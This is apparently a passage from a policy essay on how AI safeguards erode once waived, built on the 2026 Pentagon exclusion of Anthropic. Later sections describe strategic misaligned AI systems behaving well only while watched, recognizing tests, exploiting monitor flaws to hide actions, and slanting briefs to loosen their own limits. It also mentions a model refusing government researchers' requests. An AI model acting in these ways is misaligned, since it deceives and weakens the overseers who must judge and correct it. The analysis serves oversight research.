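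The department then made an exception to its ban. In a memo on 6 March, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior leaders that units could seek permission to keep using Claude after the six months, according to Reuters (2026). She limited this to "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists" and required each unit to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that the department recognized in the memo how hard removal would be and that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

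The Pentagon was slow to remove Anthropic's tools. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the waiver board, said about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

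However, MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the department's work, Claude was still in use in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran. Several sources described it as part of Maven. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It is unclear whether the late use was due to Davies's exemptions or to slow work.

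The courts have left the ban in place. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

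### Dependence on deployed systems

The March exemptions look like crisis exemptions, but they relaxed a ban on a supplier that insisted on safeguards, rather than a safeguard itself. Dependence on a deployed system therefore helped keep a model with limits in service, the reverse of the usual worry.

The case is still good evidence about moving costs. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that the department could not have removed it quickly, and that such systems are "not just plug and play". In terms of Coate and Morris's model, the department's existing investment in Claude created a large moving cost, s. This delayed the change but did not prevent it, because Hegseth wanted the change and rival models were available.

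The Pentagon has since tried to make s smaller. Michael told reporters it had been a mistake to rely solely on one model, and Hegseth's memo requires systems to be built so that other firms can replace their parts. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but not to restore a limit. If every contract allows any lawful use, the department can swap one model for another each month while its staff and plans still depend on having no limits.

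Human approval shows how that could happen. Suppose a rule requires an officer to spend half an hour checking each target. Checking a thousand targets a day would take 500 hours, so about 21 officers would have to be working at every moment. If the rule allows two minutes, one or two are enough. A command that has planned its war around the two-minute check would need about 60 more trained people, working in three shifts, to go back to half an hour, or it would have to strike fewer targets. Under either rule, officials could truthfully say that a person approves every strike. The review times are invented, and whether anything similar happened in Iran is conjecture. The pace of a thousand targets a day is real, though, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a book's claim that Maven has since allowed 5,000 in a day.

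### When the customer wants the limit gone

In the poultry case, companies pressed the regulator to keep an exemption. Here the government, as the customer, put pressure on the company. An exemption can therefore start to persist without lobbying by the firms that benefit, although they may lobby later. By May the department had cleared eight suppliers for its most sensitive networks, up from one, and any of them that accepted looser terms has business to protect. They might lobby to keep those terms, but that is conjecture.

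The stronger effect may be on competition. In the second version of the ferry game, joint inspection was stable because an operator that stopped inspecting on its own earned 0.5 less. If the ministry charged operators more than 0.5 for inspecting, an operator would earn more by stopping, and joint inspection would collapse. The Pentagon imposed a similar penalty when it excluded a developer because of the limits the developer placed on its AI.

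The appeals court's reasoning could let the government use the supply chain risk charge in future disputes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that a supplier can be such a risk without hostile intent. They relied partly on an episode in which the model declined requests from government researchers, and on Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that, under the majority's reading, the way a developer trains a model to behave can count against the developer. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

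Anthropic has been able to bear the cost of the exclusion. It says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters and Al Jazeera. But it kept both limits and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have found it harder to keep the limits.

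A company can also face a backlash for going without limits. OpenAI signed a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced fierce criticism from inside and outside the company. Public attention led OpenAI to restore a safeguard quickly, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, at least while a dispute is in the news.

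### Evaluators who cannot keep up

Of the mechanisms, the loss of inspectors had the best support in the historical cases, and the conditions for it look present here. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon went from one supplier to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that made reliable, controllable AI systems a priority. He assigned no office or money to this, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and he repeated the demand that new models enter service within about a month.

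If each of the eight suppliers releases a new model every two months, and one team needs six weeks to evaluate a model properly, the department has 48 models a year to evaluate and needs six teams. A single supplier's models would not fill one team's time. Even with six teams, no evaluation finishes within 30 days of a model's public release unless the team gets the model earlier.

Evaluators cannot catch up later as nursing-home inspectors could, because by the time they finish testing a model, the department may be about to replace it. An evaluator who is always two months behind may therefore never have a long backlog, yet most of the models in service will not have been fully tested.

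Civilian evaluators could face the same problem. The main public evaluators are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test developers' models largely by agreement with the developers. They recruit from the same small pool of specialists as those companies, which can pay far more. If a quarter of an institute's experienced evaluators left each year and each replacement took a year to train, trainees would hold a fifth of its posts at any time. If developers also shortened the period in which outsiders can test a model before release, the institutes might be unable to use the longer period once it was restored. This is conjecture, but it follows the pattern at the FDA, which hired 105 investigators and lost 105.

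One pressure favours keeping safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it in the field. Commanders who want their staff to use AI therefore have their own reason to want it tested, just as wartime labour officials had reason to refuse longer hours that would reduce output.

### Staff who join after a safeguard is dropped

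Hegseth told his AI office to align all the department's existing AI guidance with the memo. He described barriers to adopting AI as "vestiges of legacy information technology and modes of warfare". Someone who joins the Pentagon in 2028 may find guidance that no longer includes a testing requirement and a memo that describes such requirements as relics, but none of the explanatory notes that Kletz recommended.

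Staff also turn over faster than in the ferry ministry, because American service members typically change posts every few years. If a third of an office's staff leave each year, 30 per cent of the original staff remain after three years and 13 per cent after five. Many of the replacements will have worked with AI only at the new speed.

Forgetting and fading attention will probably affect some safeguards more than others. Two lawsuits and months of news coverage have recorded why Anthropic wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so people are unlikely to forget that argument soon, even if the limits never return. A test that the waiver board drops at a monthly meeting may leave no such record. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has already missed one of its own deadlines, Hegseth's July date for first demonstrations of his priority AI projects, and made no statement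 about the projects' status. That deadline concerned progress rather than safety, so it is only weak evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a safeguard that was due to return.

### A quiet record from a strategic system

Officials will eventually point out that nothing terrible has happened since they relaxed a safeguard. For ferries, ten years without a disaster were only 1.09 times as likely under the lower of two risks as under the higher. For some AI systems, the ratio could be exactly 1, in which case a period without disaster would not help tell a lower risk from a higher one.

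Suppose an official is considering whether a system that helps run a supply network is aligned, or misaligned and strategic. A misaligned, strategic system would behave well as long as misbehaving would get it caught and corrected, and would act differently from an aligned one only when it could gain by doing so.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Ignoring ordinary errors, an aligned system goes ten years without incident with probability 1, and so does the strategic system if no good opportunity arises in that time. The ratio is therefore 1, and an official who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should still think so after ten years, or after a million uneventful tasks. Ordinary errors don't change the ratio if both systems make them at the same rate.

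More experience would eventually settle the question about ferries, because a hull can crack whether or not an inspector is present. Experience cannot settle it for the strategic system, because its good behaviour depends on the conditions that produced the record. Monitoring may be one of those conditions, in which case an official who removes a monitor because it has never caught anything would be removing what prevented the bad behaviour.

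The ratio is 1 only if a misaligned system would never give itself away. If it gave itself away in 5 per cent of months, it would have a 29 per cent chance of going two years unnoticed. Two years without an incident would then be 3.4 times as likely with an aligned system, and would raise the official's confidence in alignment from 50 to 77 per cent. Some models did give themselves away in 2026 by breaching outside organizations' systems during tests, which was among the reasons for that year's pauses in training. Those incidents are weak evidence of how often a more capable system would do so.

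Tests can also produce evidence, because testers can create apparent opportunities to misbehave instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose a test catches a misaligned system one time in ten and never flags an aligned one. If the results are independent, a misaligned system has about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 such tests. An official who initially thought misalignment as likely as not would, after seeing 20 passes, put its chance at about 11 per cent.

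That calculation fails if the system can tell a test from real work. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned system recognizes every test of this kind and passes them all. It would then have a 56 per cent chance of passing 20 tests, and the official's estimate would fall only to 36 per cent. More tests of the same kind could not bring it below a third. Testers therefore gain more from a new kind of test than from repeating an old one. They can also examine the model's internal workings, which do not depend on how it behaves during a test.

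Monitoring can miss evidence if agents exploit a flaw in the monitor to hide their actions, which the outside review of OpenAI's systems showed was possible. Complete logs help because investigators can re-examine them with better tools. If nobody records an action, the evidence is lost for good, as it was for unrecorded smokestack emissions in April 2020.

The order in which officials relax safeguards matters. If they drop a limit on use but keep the tests and monitoring, they can still learn whether dropping it was safe. If they drop the tests and monitoring first, they will have only a lack of reported incidents to go on, which is no evidence that a strategic system is safe.

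### AI systems as advocates

Unlike a ferry, an AI system can write the argument for inspecting it less often, and parts of the Pentagon already use one for their paperwork. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring him a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". In his memo, Hegseth aims to give AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel. According to the BBC's sources, officials often used Maven, which included Claude, to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. NASA's top-level review before one of the 1985 shuttle flights also relied on a single page, which did not mention the cold.

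From here the argument is conjecture, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the system has no aims of its own. A busy official asks it to argue for renewing a waiver and gets a fluent case within a minute, and nobody asks for the case against. This is plausible given existing evidence on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Kane and Chaudhry describe the bias as well documented and warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite it. But that research concerns trust in a system's advice about a task, and does not test whether officials would accept a system's advice about its own limits.

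In the stronger form, a misaligned system slants its drafts towards looser limits because those limits would serve its aims. It could describe a test as redundant, leave a near miss out of a summary or slightly understate the downsides of a waiver, and each change would look like ordinary editing. Unlike the lobbyists in the earlier cases, it would also help write the evidence that officials use to judge it.

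AI systems that produce arguments cheaply could also help people who oppose a waiver. In the ferry example, each passenger stood to gain $10 a year from inspections, too little to pay for a campaign. If an AI system can read the waiver, find the missing data and draft an objection for a few cents, a scattered group becomes easier to organize, and Olson's imbalance shrinks. This works only if the waiver is public, so it would not help people affected by a classified one.

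An official can check for both forms by asking the system to argue the opposite case from the same facts. If its argument for keeping the limit is just as convincing, its first argument was not evidence for removing it, because the system would have written that argument whether or not the limit should go. A fact that someone else can verify, such as a test result, could change the official's mind, but only if somebody has kept the tests.
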